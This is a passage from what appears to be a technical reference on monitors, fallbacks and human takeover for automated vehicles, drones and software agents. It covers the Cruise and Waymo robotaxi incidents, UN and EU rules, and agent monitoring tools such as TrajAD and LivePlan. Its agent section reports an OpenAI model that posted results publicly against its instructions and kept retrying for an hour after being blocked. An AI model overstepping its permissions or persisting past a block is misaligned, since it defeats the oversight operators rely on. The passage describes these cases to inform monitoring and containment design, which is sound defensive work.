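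The 100 per cent follows from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. It also measures only whether the drone reached the site the language model chose, not whether the model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, recognised 89 per cent of the hazards and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless scenes. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82 per cent of the hazards and wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the harmless scenes.

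GPT-4 was the better judge but much slower, averaging 18.9 seconds on the drone's task compared with 3.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 1.5 seconds used in the simulation came from another team's measurements with a different style of prompt. An answer that took 18.9 seconds would have arrived long after the simulated drone's four-second plans had ended. Newer models will have different speeds, but careful reasoning still conflicts with a short $K$.

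The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo in flights with a real drone. When another drone occupied the landing box, the model sent the aircraft to an alternative site, and when both were occupied it had the aircraft hover in a holding zone. The drone slowed down for an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground until the model classified it as harmless. These were a few demonstrations at no more than 1 metre per second, so they show that the parts can work together but not how often the system fails.

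The fast check could also raise too many alarms. In most of the tests on written scenes, the threshold allowed false flags on about 5 per cent of normal observations. If a drone waits three seconds for each cluster of flags, it might spend much of its flight slowed down. The 2026 failure detectors for robot policies described earlier add at most a few milliseconds to each step and could supply a better fast alarm. They do not keep a landing site within reach, so the robot would still need a planner that does.

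### When the answer is late

For the real drone, the researchers sent the slow model 500 test queries and set $K$ at 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95 per cent of the responses arrived. About one query in 20 could therefore be late. No responses were late during the flights, but there were too few flights to expect many late responses.

If the answer takes longer than $K$, the guarantee no longer applies. The shared part of the plans has ended, and the drone must commit to a branch without knowing which is safe. If it keeps flying towards its goal, it may no longer be able to take any of the branches. The paper leaves the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work.

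The proof shows that every fallback on the list is still reachable at the deadline, so a timer could select a default at step $K$ and the drone would still keep within its physical limits and reach that site in time. But the default might be the one site with another drone on it. Engineers should choose a default that is acceptable in nearly every scene, perhaps the holding zone, and count each timeout as a judgement made without the slow model.

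A larger $K$ makes timeouts rarer, but the plans must then stay identical for longer, and the drone can reach fewer fallbacks from the end of the shared part. If $K$ is large enough, the drone might have to stop in mid-air after each alarm, or the slow model might have only one option left to choose.

### Shared failures

All these designs assume that whatever defeats the learned component leaves the monitor and the fallback working. That assumption can fail in several places.

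Sensors are the most obvious shared dependency. In the taxiing study, the autoencoder used the same camera images as the perception network and was trained on images from the same clear mornings. Dirt on the lens would affect both. In AESOP, the fast and slow checks both depend on the object detector's descriptions. When Sinha and colleagues tested the fast check in a driving simulator, one of the hazards was a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, which a car might mistake for a real sign. The object detector often described real signs as images of signs too. The best text-based check had an accuracy of only 0.70 with these descriptions, but 0.94 after the researchers corrected them. They attribute the errors to the simulator's artificial graphics, but a real camera will also produce unfamiliar images.

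It is harder to notice when the monitor and the fallback share a model of the physics. If both assume the road is dry, the monitor will switch too late on ice and the fallback will brake too weakly to make up for it. AESOP's real drone had a mild version of this problem. Its model left out the upward push of air near the ground, and the external cameras that tracked its position had a blind spot above the alternative landing site. The drone jumped slightly before it landed.

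If the network, monitor and fallback share a computer, a heavy load can slow all three at once and lengthen the delay $\tau$ just when the van has least room. A total computer failure is worse. Taiwan's air force has said that one could have caused the loss of an F-16V in January 2026, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), though investigators had not established the cause. The loss increased pressure to fit Auto GCAS to the fleet, but Auto GCAS acts through the aircraft's flight controls, so it could not help if it depended on the failed computer.

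A small calculation shows how much shared causes matter. Suppose the network fails dangerously $f$ times an hour, the protection fails independently in a share $q$ of those cases, and in a further share $\beta$ the same cause disables both. The rate of unprotected failures is

$$h = f\,[\beta + (1 - \beta)\,q].$$

If the network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and $q = 0.01$, an unprotected failure occurs on average once in 100,000 hours, provided the network and its protection fail independently. If one network failure in ten also disables the protection ($\beta = 0.1$), the average interval falls to about 9,200 hours. Making the monitor and fallback ten times more reliable raises it only to about 9,900 hours. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 instead raises it to about 50,000 hours.

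Two measures partly answer the objection. The first is a fallback that needs very little information. A landed drone doesn't need to detect obstacles, and the taxiing aircraft can brake without a camera. The second is to calibrate the monitor on failures of the complete system, as fallback-safe MPC does. If dirt on the lens lowers the anomaly score in the recorded failures, calibration lowers the threshold to compensate, even if nobody knows the reason. Calibration covers only the shared causes that appear in those records.

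The stored fallback plan helps with timing faults because it already exists when the alarm comes. If the monitor misses its deadline, a watchdog on a separate processor can treat that as an alarm and start the plan.

Full separation can also cause problems. Uber, for example, switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly to avoid conflicts with its own system. Separate systems need an agreed order of priority, and engineers have to test them together.

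Even a simple fallback measurement can fail when it is needed. If the van's wheels lock on ice, its wheel sensors will show a speed of zero while it is still sliding, and a fallback that relies on them may register that the van has reached a safe state. Radar could measure the speed over the ground instead, but if the monitor uses the same radar to measure the clear distance ahead, one fault could disable both. Engineers can look for such links through fault injection. They cut power to one sensor at a time, overload the computer or wet the test track, and check whether the monitor and the fallback both still work.

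## What the fail-safe response does: stopping, degraded operation, handing over to a person

The van's fallback can stop it within 18.75 metres, but stopping helps only if the van can safely stay where it stops. It can do so at the kerb, but stopping on a level crossing would leave it in more danger than before. The right response therefore depends on where the system is and which of its parts still work.

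### Four responses and their side effects

| Response | Time needed | What must still work | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Seconds (2.5 for the van at full braking) | Brakes | Traffic behind hits the vehicle, or the vehicle blocks the road |
| Continue at reduced capability | Starts almost at once, may last for hours | Some sensing, steering and power | A second fault finds no spare part left |
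| Return to a known place | Minutes to hours, depending on the distance | Propulsion, navigation and enough energy | An impaired machine travels past people and obstacles |
| Hand over to a person | Seconds in a vehicle, possibly minutes by remote link | The alert, the link, the person, and control of the system until the person has it | Nobody is in effective control during the handover |

How hard the van should brake depends on the traffic behind it as well as the obstacle ahead. Suppose a car follows 15 metres behind at the same 15 metres per second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 6 m/s². The car needs 41.25 metres to stop. If the van brakes at 6 m/s², the car has only 33.75 metres and hits it. If the van brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 9.4 metres further, and the car stops just under 2 metres behind it. A fallback that always brakes as hard as it can would cause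 this collision even if the road ahead were empty.

Degraded operation often means driving slowly on the remaining sensors. At 5 metres per second the van can stop in about 2 metres, so it could drive slowly out of a junction using radar alone. Owners have a reason to keep operating it this way, because a van that can still finish its deliveries earns money. But the longer it drives without a working camera, the more likely it is that a radar fault will leave it unable to detect obstacles.

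The third response, returning to a known place, has a deadline that can pass before anything goes wrong. In still air, a drone with an airspeed of 10 metres per second and 20 minutes of battery can fly out for 10 minutes and come back. With a tailwind of 3 metres per second on the way out, its ground speed is 13 metres per second going out and 7 coming back, so it must turn round after seven minutes, 5.5 kilometres from home. If it is still flying out when an alarm comes in the ninth minute, home is no longer in the recoverable set, and the drone needs another landing site.

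Engineers can also chain the responses. The van might slow down, clear the junction and stop at the kerb before calling a person, so that the slow handover happens when there is time for it.

### Why an aircraft cannot copy a factory robot

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has one of the simplest safe states. Its controller cuts power to the motors, brakes lock the joints, and the arm can stay like that for days. But if the arm has pinned someone against a bench, the locked joints keep them pinned, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes.

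An aeroplane starts to descend when it cuts engine power. Its safe state is on the ground, but regulators allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes where the nearest suitable airport is three hours away on one engine. If one engine fails at that distance, the other engine, the flight controls and the navigation must all work for those three hours. Designers therefore fit several independent copies of these parts, and the first response to a fault is usually to keep flying with one fewer. A four-rotor drone has even less margin for error, because it starts to fall as soon as its motors stop.

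Distance can also rule out handing over to a person. NASA's *HR-39* requires crewed spacecraft to be able to perform, without support from Earth, every function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA's rationale adds that the spacecraft must be able to make itself safe if the crew are incapacitated. The design therefore cannot depend on people, though they may still help.

### The minimal risk condition

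Cars are an intermediate case between the robot and the aircraft, because they can stop almost anywhere but some of those places aren't safe to stay in. Automotive engineers call the state a fail-safe response aims for the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, a set of definitions published by the engineering society SAE, where it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the term's name, the definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope.

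Regulators have asked for somewhat more. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a person stays available in the driver's seat. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers the regulation, requires the car to stop in the area that minimises risk as far as circumstances allow. That may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, the car's own lane. A maker may set the system's top speed above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during this manoeuvre, presumably because a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous. Changing lanes requires sensors that cover the side and rear, and the failure may be in one of those sensors.

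The choice between stopping at once and first moving out of the way was central to the best-documented robotaxi accident since Tempe.

### Cruise, San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman reconstructed the following sequence using reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

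| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car sent steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hit her at 8.3 m/s; its software classified the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
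| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | It moved off again to pull over, dragging her beneath it |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spun because her body resisted the motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggered a degraded mode, which slowed the car gradually |
| 8.8 | The car came to its final stop, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The woman survived with severe injuries. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided it. The car's software had tracked her and the Nissan on paths that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them.

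The stop at 1.78 seconds was close to a safe state, but the car started moving again a twentieth of a second later. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision, including the point of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this collision as lateral, so the car pulled over. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the software had made this decision because it misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

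Pulling over requires far more information than standing still, because the car has to know what is around and underneath it. That information is worst during a collision. The sensors had poor coverage close to the bodywork, and the software had lost track of the woman before the impact. Her legs were visible in a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. A crude anomaly signal, the spinning wheel, ended the manoeuvre. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

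Remote staff connected within five seconds, but that was about three seconds too late. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them after any detected collision. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a short time. He suggests that public anger over earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have led the designers to favour moving the car promptly. This is plausible, but the reports do not establish it.

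Cruise changed the collision software so that the car would stay where it was in the same circumstances, and recalled all 950 copies of the old version. It estimated that without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company failed to disclose. The software change addresses only the mistaken decision to pull over, while Koopman also lists the slow braking, the lost tracking and the fact that a bystander, rather than Cruise, called the emergency services.

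### Waymo, San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Two years later in the same city, cars caused trouble by staying where they were. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to cross. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A car that asked for confirmation waited at the junction for an answer.

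For the first few hours this worked. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and that answers slowed. It suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

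*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFMTA thinks the incident count is low because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also concedes that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

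Each car's response was reasonable on its own, since it stopped and requested help when it was uncertain. The trouble came from hundreds of cars relying on the same group of remote assistants. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 20 assistants can each settle two requests a minute, or 40 in total, and the fleet normally sends 30. If a power cut doubles that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait ten minutes. A test with one car and one assistant would never reveal this backlog.

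Two days after the power cut, Koopman told *Fortune* (2025) that the cars' software had not failed and that this was an "operational management failure". That seems right but incomplete, because making the cars wait without limit was a design decision. The surge of requests was what this reference calls a collective anomaly. No single car could detect it, and Waymo had no automatic alarm for it. Waymo has since added an alarm triggered by a sudden rise in requests about dead signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. This second change removes a human check from many crossings. Whether that reduces safety depends on how often the assistants used to say no, which Waymo has not published.

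California also changed its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the car manually. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies must, within two minutes, direct their fleets to leave it. At 5.32 p.m. during the December power cut, the city sent companies an "avoid the area" message about a fire, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo car removed. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car boxed in by traffic may take much longer to leave.

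An "always stop" rule would have helped with Cruise's car, which moved when it should have stayed still, but it would have made the problem worse for Waymo's cars, which were already failing to move when they should have. Both companies relied on remote staff to handle situations the software could not, and in both cases the staff were too slow.

### How quickly a person can take over

Someone who takes over has to notice the alert, understand the situation and act. A driver who has been reading looks up, finds the wheel and pedals, works out what the traffic is doing, and then steers or brakes. The driver can touch the wheel before understanding the situation, so a test that stops timing at the first touch underestimates how long the takeover takes.

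Researchers usually measure takeover time in a driving simulator, from the request to the driver's first real input. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and when the situation was less urgent. They were faster if they had practised a takeover earlier in the experiment. Takeover times were also less predictable in conditions that slowed drivers down, because the spread grew with the average.

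Many takeover studies test emergencies, in which drivers react quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph with no hazard in sight. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Typical times rose from about 4.5 seconds to about 6 when the drivers had been reading. The drivers may have taken their time because there was no danger, so these figures suit a planned handover better than an emergency.

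Drivers who take over quickly can also do it badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally responded less well. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering settled.

All of these times are too long for the van's emergency. The van has 2.75 seconds before it must brake, and detection takes 2.1 seconds on average, which leaves the driver about 0.65 seconds. Even a driver who needed only the pooled average of 2.7 seconds to take over would be about two seconds late.

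Real takeovers are probably slower than most experiments suggest. A volunteer in a simulator knows that something will happen within the hour and may face several takeover requests. If a car raised one alarm per 1,000 hours, someone who used it for eight hours every working day would meet one about twice a year, with no recent practice and little reason to expect it. Sitting idle makes this worse. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps began to miss more of them within the first half hour. Rarity alone also makes people miss more. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Those studies measured misses rather than delays, but someone who misses the first sign of trouble has to wait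 for a stronger one. The Tempe operator, who was looking down for most of the last six seconds, is an example.

Designers want handovers to be rare, because fewer false alarms keep the person's trust and demand less of their attention. But rare handovers also leave the person out of practice. Regular drills and software that checks whether the person is still paying attention partly solve this problem.

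### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, in force since 22 January 2021 according to the United Nations, sets time limits based on these human limits. When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, a visible warning with a sound or vibration. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, and brings itself to a stop. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The system must keep driving until the driver takes over or the manoeuvre begins.

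| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m | 14 seconds |
| 130 km/h, the highest speed allowed | 361 m | 163 m | About 525 m | 19 seconds |

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never reacts. At a steady 130 km/h, that means issuing it at least half a kilometre ahead.

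Ten seconds is well above the pooled average of 2.7, and most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have taken over in that time. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, by which time the car would already have stopped. The regulation's main strength is that the car stops instead of crashing when the driver fails to respond. But on Merat and colleagues' figures, ten seconds is far too short for steering to settle, so a driver who takes over in time may still drive badly for the first half minute.

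The timetable also depends on the system being able to keep driving for those ten seconds. When a severe failure prevents this, the regulation lets the manoeuvre start at once and allows for the possibility that the car no longer meets the other requirements. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve without waiting for anyone.

The car also checks that a driver is available. It must detect signs of this on at least two criteria, such as blinking and head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues the transition demand. A driver who fell unconscious could therefore sit for 45 seconds before the demand and another ten before the car began its manoeuvre. This delay is acceptable only because the system should be driving normally throughout.

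These figures come from the 01 series of amendments. The Council of the European Union listed Regulation 157 among the many rules that UNECE's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, so designers should check the current text.

### The newer UN rules on automated driving systems

At that June meeting, the forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

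The approach differs from Regulation 157. A session report reproduced with UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes rules that rely more on the maker's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits vehicles with no driver to hand over to, and it lets the time allowed vary with the situation. It also depends more on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case, because outsiders have fewer fixed figures, such as the ten seconds, to check.

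UNECE's *ADS* (2026) replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of the draft, which is a more modest claim about the safety of stopping. The reporting rules may still have a gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, noted that makers had to report failing to reach this condition but did not have to report reaching it in an unsafe place, or conflicts with other road users on the way. On that reading, a robotaxi that stopped in front of an ambulance would count as a success. The forum revised the draft after April, so the final wording may differ.

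### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and some safety components. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including detecting and dealing with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, and they must be able to interpret and override the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

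Article 14 sets no limit on how long a person may take to notice an anomaly, or how long the system may keep running after someone presses the stop button. Nor does it generally fix how many systems one person may oversee. A stop button that took an hour to work would meet the article's literal wording but probably not its purpose, since the article also requires oversight to prevent or minimise risks and to be proportionate to them. If a system can do harm in three seconds, human oversight seems unlikely to achieve that without an automatic fallback. Providers have to make this argument themselves, using measured times for their own system and staff.

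The phrase "halt in a safe state" also assumes that halting leads to a safe state. This is true of a program that ranks job applicants, but not always of a car or an aircraft. The problem mostly doesn't arise for cars and aircraft under the Act as adopted in 2024, because Article 2(2) means that Article 14 does not apply to them directly. The EU is instead supposed to take Article 14's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors.

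Article 14 does not apply yet, because it is among the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Returning to normal operation

Once the van has stopped at the kerb, someone or something must decide when the network may drive again. Regulation 157 gives that decision to the driver. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system switches itself off, and the car must not move away without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, and only if the system passes its self-check and no failure affects its safe operation. Requiring a restart prevents the system from resuming on its own, which the Cruise car did, but the restart does not repair anything.

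This rule is practical for one driver in one car, but it would have been a poor one for Waymo, whose cars resolved more than 1,500 stops without anyone going to them. It is more sensible to base the response on why the car stopped. If it was unsure about a junction, a remote assistant who can see the junction may clear it. If it stopped because of a collision or a suspected fault, someone should inspect the car first. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that in December some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free them in a particular order. An assistant who sees one car at a time can't plan that order.

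Evidence that the symptom has gone is quick to gather and easy to overrate. Suppose the tilted camera drops back into place, and the van runs its CUSUM arithmetic in reverse, adding up evidence that the camera is healthy. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a camera that is still tilted below one in a million, the evidence must reach $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$. Each reading adds 0.5 on average, so this takes about 28 readings, or 2.8 seconds. These readings would make it almost certain that the camera is straight now, but they wouldn't show whether the bolt is secure. The bolt is still loose, so somebody has to find it before the fallback can safely end.

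For a fault in software, the equivalent evidence is a corrected version and a test of it. Cruise put its update on cars with human supervisors first and said it would install it on the driverless fleet before resuming. It also said that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October, which is necessary but covers only one event. The fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a collision of this kind to show by driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that one now happens less than once in 10 million miles. In practice, the evidence has to come mostly from simulation and from an argument about why the mistake happened.

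A regulator may also have to approve a return to service. California's utilities commission has asked whether its staff should be able to reinstate a suspended permit once the motor vehicle department has restored its own permit and the company has shown how it resolved the problem. Waymo supports this and would keep formal filings for unusual cases. Staff can decide faster than a formal filing allows, but the affected city has less chance to object.

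A system that returns to normal too easily may switch back and forth. If the van's camera alternates between a second tilted and a second straight, and a sensitive monitor switches controllers each time, the steering can jerk at every switch and neither controller has time to finish a manoeuvre. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for returning to normal operation than for leaving it. The van might switch to the fallback when the camera and radar disagree by an average of 40 centimetres, and return only after the average gap has stayed below 10 centimetres for a full minute. Likewise, if the fallback takes over at 24.75 metres from an obstacle, the network should not get control back at 25.

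A minimum time in the fallback slows the alternation but doesn't end it, because an intermittent fault can disappear for a minute and then return. To end it, the system can limit the number of switches. For example, after the third switch into the fallback within a day, the van could stay there until a mechanic has signed it off. The limit has to be low enough to catch a loose bolt and high enough that false alarms don't take a sound van off the road, so the engineers need to know the false alarm rate before they choose it. At one false alarm an hour, a sound van would reach a limit of three in about three hours.

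## Software agents: monitoring, blocking and containment

Stopping a software agent may not prevent further damage, whereas the van can do no more once it has stopped at the kerb. The emails the agent sent have already arrived, and any account it created still works.

Suppose the company that runs the vans also has 100 agents that handle refunds and complaints. Each agent is a language model that reasons about the task, makes a tool call (a request to another program, such as an email client or a database), reads the result and chooses the next call. These steps form its trajectory.

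The van follows much the same path every day, but agents can reach the same good result through many different sequences of steps. When a parcel goes missing, one agent may read the driver's notes before it writes to the customer, and another may write first. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with a standard sequence would flag one of them needlessly. Rules about results, such as a limit on refunds, avoid this problem because they don't prescribe the steps.

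The delay between an action and its harm also varies. An email that reveals a customer's bank details does harm as soon as it arrives, but a wrong address in the database does none until the next delivery, so the company may have days to correct it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a record, nobody can restore it. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that when an attacker changes an agent's goal, the effects may not show until many actions later. Only 4.7 per cent of the 85 papers they reviewed dealt with weaknesses in how agents act through their tools.

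### How much happens before anyone looks

A monitor can check a tool call before it runs or review the trajectory afterwards. A later review can take its time and use the results of every call. The price is exposure, the number of actions that the agents complete before the review can stop them. For $n$ agents that each take $r$ actions per second, and a delay of $T$ seconds, it is

$$E = n\,r\,T.$$

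If the company's 100 agents each act every five seconds and a review takes ten minutes, they complete $100 \times 0.2 \times 600 = 12{,}000$ actions during the review. If only one agent has gone wrong, it accounts for 120 of them.

A fault can also spread when agents read one another's messages. The number of faulty agents then changes during the delay, and the number of faulty actions is

$$E = r\int_0^T n(t)\,dt.$$

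Suppose one agent is faulty at first and the number of faulty agents doubles every two minutes. Together they take about 160 actions in the first five minutes and about 1,070 in the first ten, so stopping them after five minutes instead of ten prevents about 85 per cent of those actions.

A check before each action stops the actions it catches before they take effect, but the agents have to wait for it. A two-second check lengthens each action from five seconds to seven, so the 100 agents complete about 8,600 actions in ten minutes instead of 12,000. The check also has less information than a later review, because an action may look harmless until the next few make its purpose clear.

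### Blocking what cannot be undone

The company can reserve the slow check for irreversible actions. If these make up one action in 100, the two-second check adds an average of only 0.02 seconds per action. A checker that wrongly blocks 2 per cent of legitimate actions would stop only two or three of the 120 irreversible ones, compared with about 240 if it checked all 12,000 actions. The other actions run immediately, and the company corrects any mistakes by rollback, which means restoring a state saved before the mistake.

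It is hard to know in advance which actions are reversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that was told to post its results only to an internal chat channel. It also published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as an entry in a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Similarly, once an agent has read a password, the owner has to replace it because the disclosure cannot be undone.

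Rollback can also destroy good work. If the company restores its database to its state ten minutes earlier, it loses what the other 99 agents did in that time. It therefore needs a record of which agent made each change, so that it can reverse only the faulty agent's changes, though this won't undo emails that agent has already sent.

Containment limits what agents can reach or spend, even if the monitor fails. If each agent can refund at most £50 between reviews, 100 agents can refund at most £5,000 in that time, and no program has to assess individual payments.

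### When the check does not finish

A monitoring system needs a default for checks that don't finish in time. It can fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets it run. Suppose one check in 100 times out. If the company checks all 12,000 actions, about 120 will either run unchecked or be blocked only because the check was late, depending on the default. If it checks only the 120 irreversible actions, about one check will time out. Blocking one action causes little disruption, so the company can fail closed for irreversible actions and let reversible ones run with a note for later review.

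Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose a similar policy for uncertain checks. Their example policy halts an action or fails closed if the safety checker's score is too uncertain, or if auditors have examined too few similar cases. It blocks actions that the checker scores as unsafe with high confidence and allows the rest. In their hospital example, an assistant drafts a reply to a patient who asks whether to keep taking a medicine after a possible side effect. Auditors have reviewed little advice of this kind, so the policy sends the draft for verification instead of to the patient. The paper presents a design with demonstrations, and Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that they cannot yet show evidence for all its uses.

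Failing closed can do damage too. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some duplicated and others missing. Engineers can reduce this risk by letting the agent finish or undo the current unit of work before it stops.

Persistent agents are harder to contain because they can retry after being blocked. OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying, for an hour in the GitHub case. If a checker passes 5 per cent of harmful actions, and the attempts differ enough to count as independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. A monitor should therefore count blocked attempts and pause the agent after a few.

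### TrajAD: finding the first wrong step

Rollback saves the most work if the monitor can identify the first wrong step, because the agent can then resume from just before it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model, with about 4 billion weights, to classify a trajectory as normal or anomalous and, if it is anomalous, to locate the first wrong step.

The researchers built the training data from successful trajectories on 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical work. They altered one step in each trajectory and had a language model continue from there, so they knew where every anomaly began. The collection holds 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. The agent fails at the task in roughly a third of the anomalous trajectories, wastes steps in another third, and in the rest carries on although the task is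 impossible or already finished.

The detection score below combines precision and recall. The location score counts an answer only if it names the exact step and describes the error in roughly the right words.

| Test | Same model without the training | TrajAD, trained without this kind of task | TrajAD, trained on every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, detection | 70.4% | Not tested | 81.8% |
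| All tasks, location | 5.5% | Not tested | 53.8% |
| Simulated physical work, detection | 70.9% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Simulated physical work, location | 11.5% | 38.3% | 52.5% |

TrajAD's ability to detect errors carried over well to an unfamiliar kind of task, but its ability to locate them did not. Even on familiar tasks, an agent that relied on TrajAD would often return to the wrong step. If it went back too few steps, the error would remain in its history. Going back several extra steps is probably safer when the steps are easy to repeat.

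The experiments scored recorded trajectories and did not measure delay. In deployment, TrajAD would check at fixed intervals. If it checked every ten steps, an agent could take up to nine more steps after a mistake before the next check, and some of those steps could be irreversible.

### Interrupting a programming agent

In August 2026, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues reported tests of LivePlan, a monitor they built for agents that repair reported bugs, in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. LivePlan checks agents while they are still working. After the agent proposes a step and before the step runs, LivePlan uses fixed rules to compare the agent's trajectory with the expected order of work, which is to find the bug, reproduce it, change the code and test the change.

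LivePlan blocks a step that skips part of this order, such as submitting an untested repair, or that repeats a loop. It advises without blocking when the agent revisits an earlier action or spends more than seven steps in a row on one phase, because a hard bug may require either. The researchers based the seven-step limit on unmonitored runs, in which the longest such stretch averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. Those averages are so close that the rule must flag many runs that would have succeeded, which is a good reason to advise instead of block.

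A stronger language model writes the advice at most once every five steps. In between, the agent gets a standard message. The table shows results on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software problems. "Lost" tasks are those the agent solved without help but failed with it.

| Model doing the repairs | Solved without a monitor | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan | Lost with advice every five steps | Lost with LivePlan |
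|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 | 2 |
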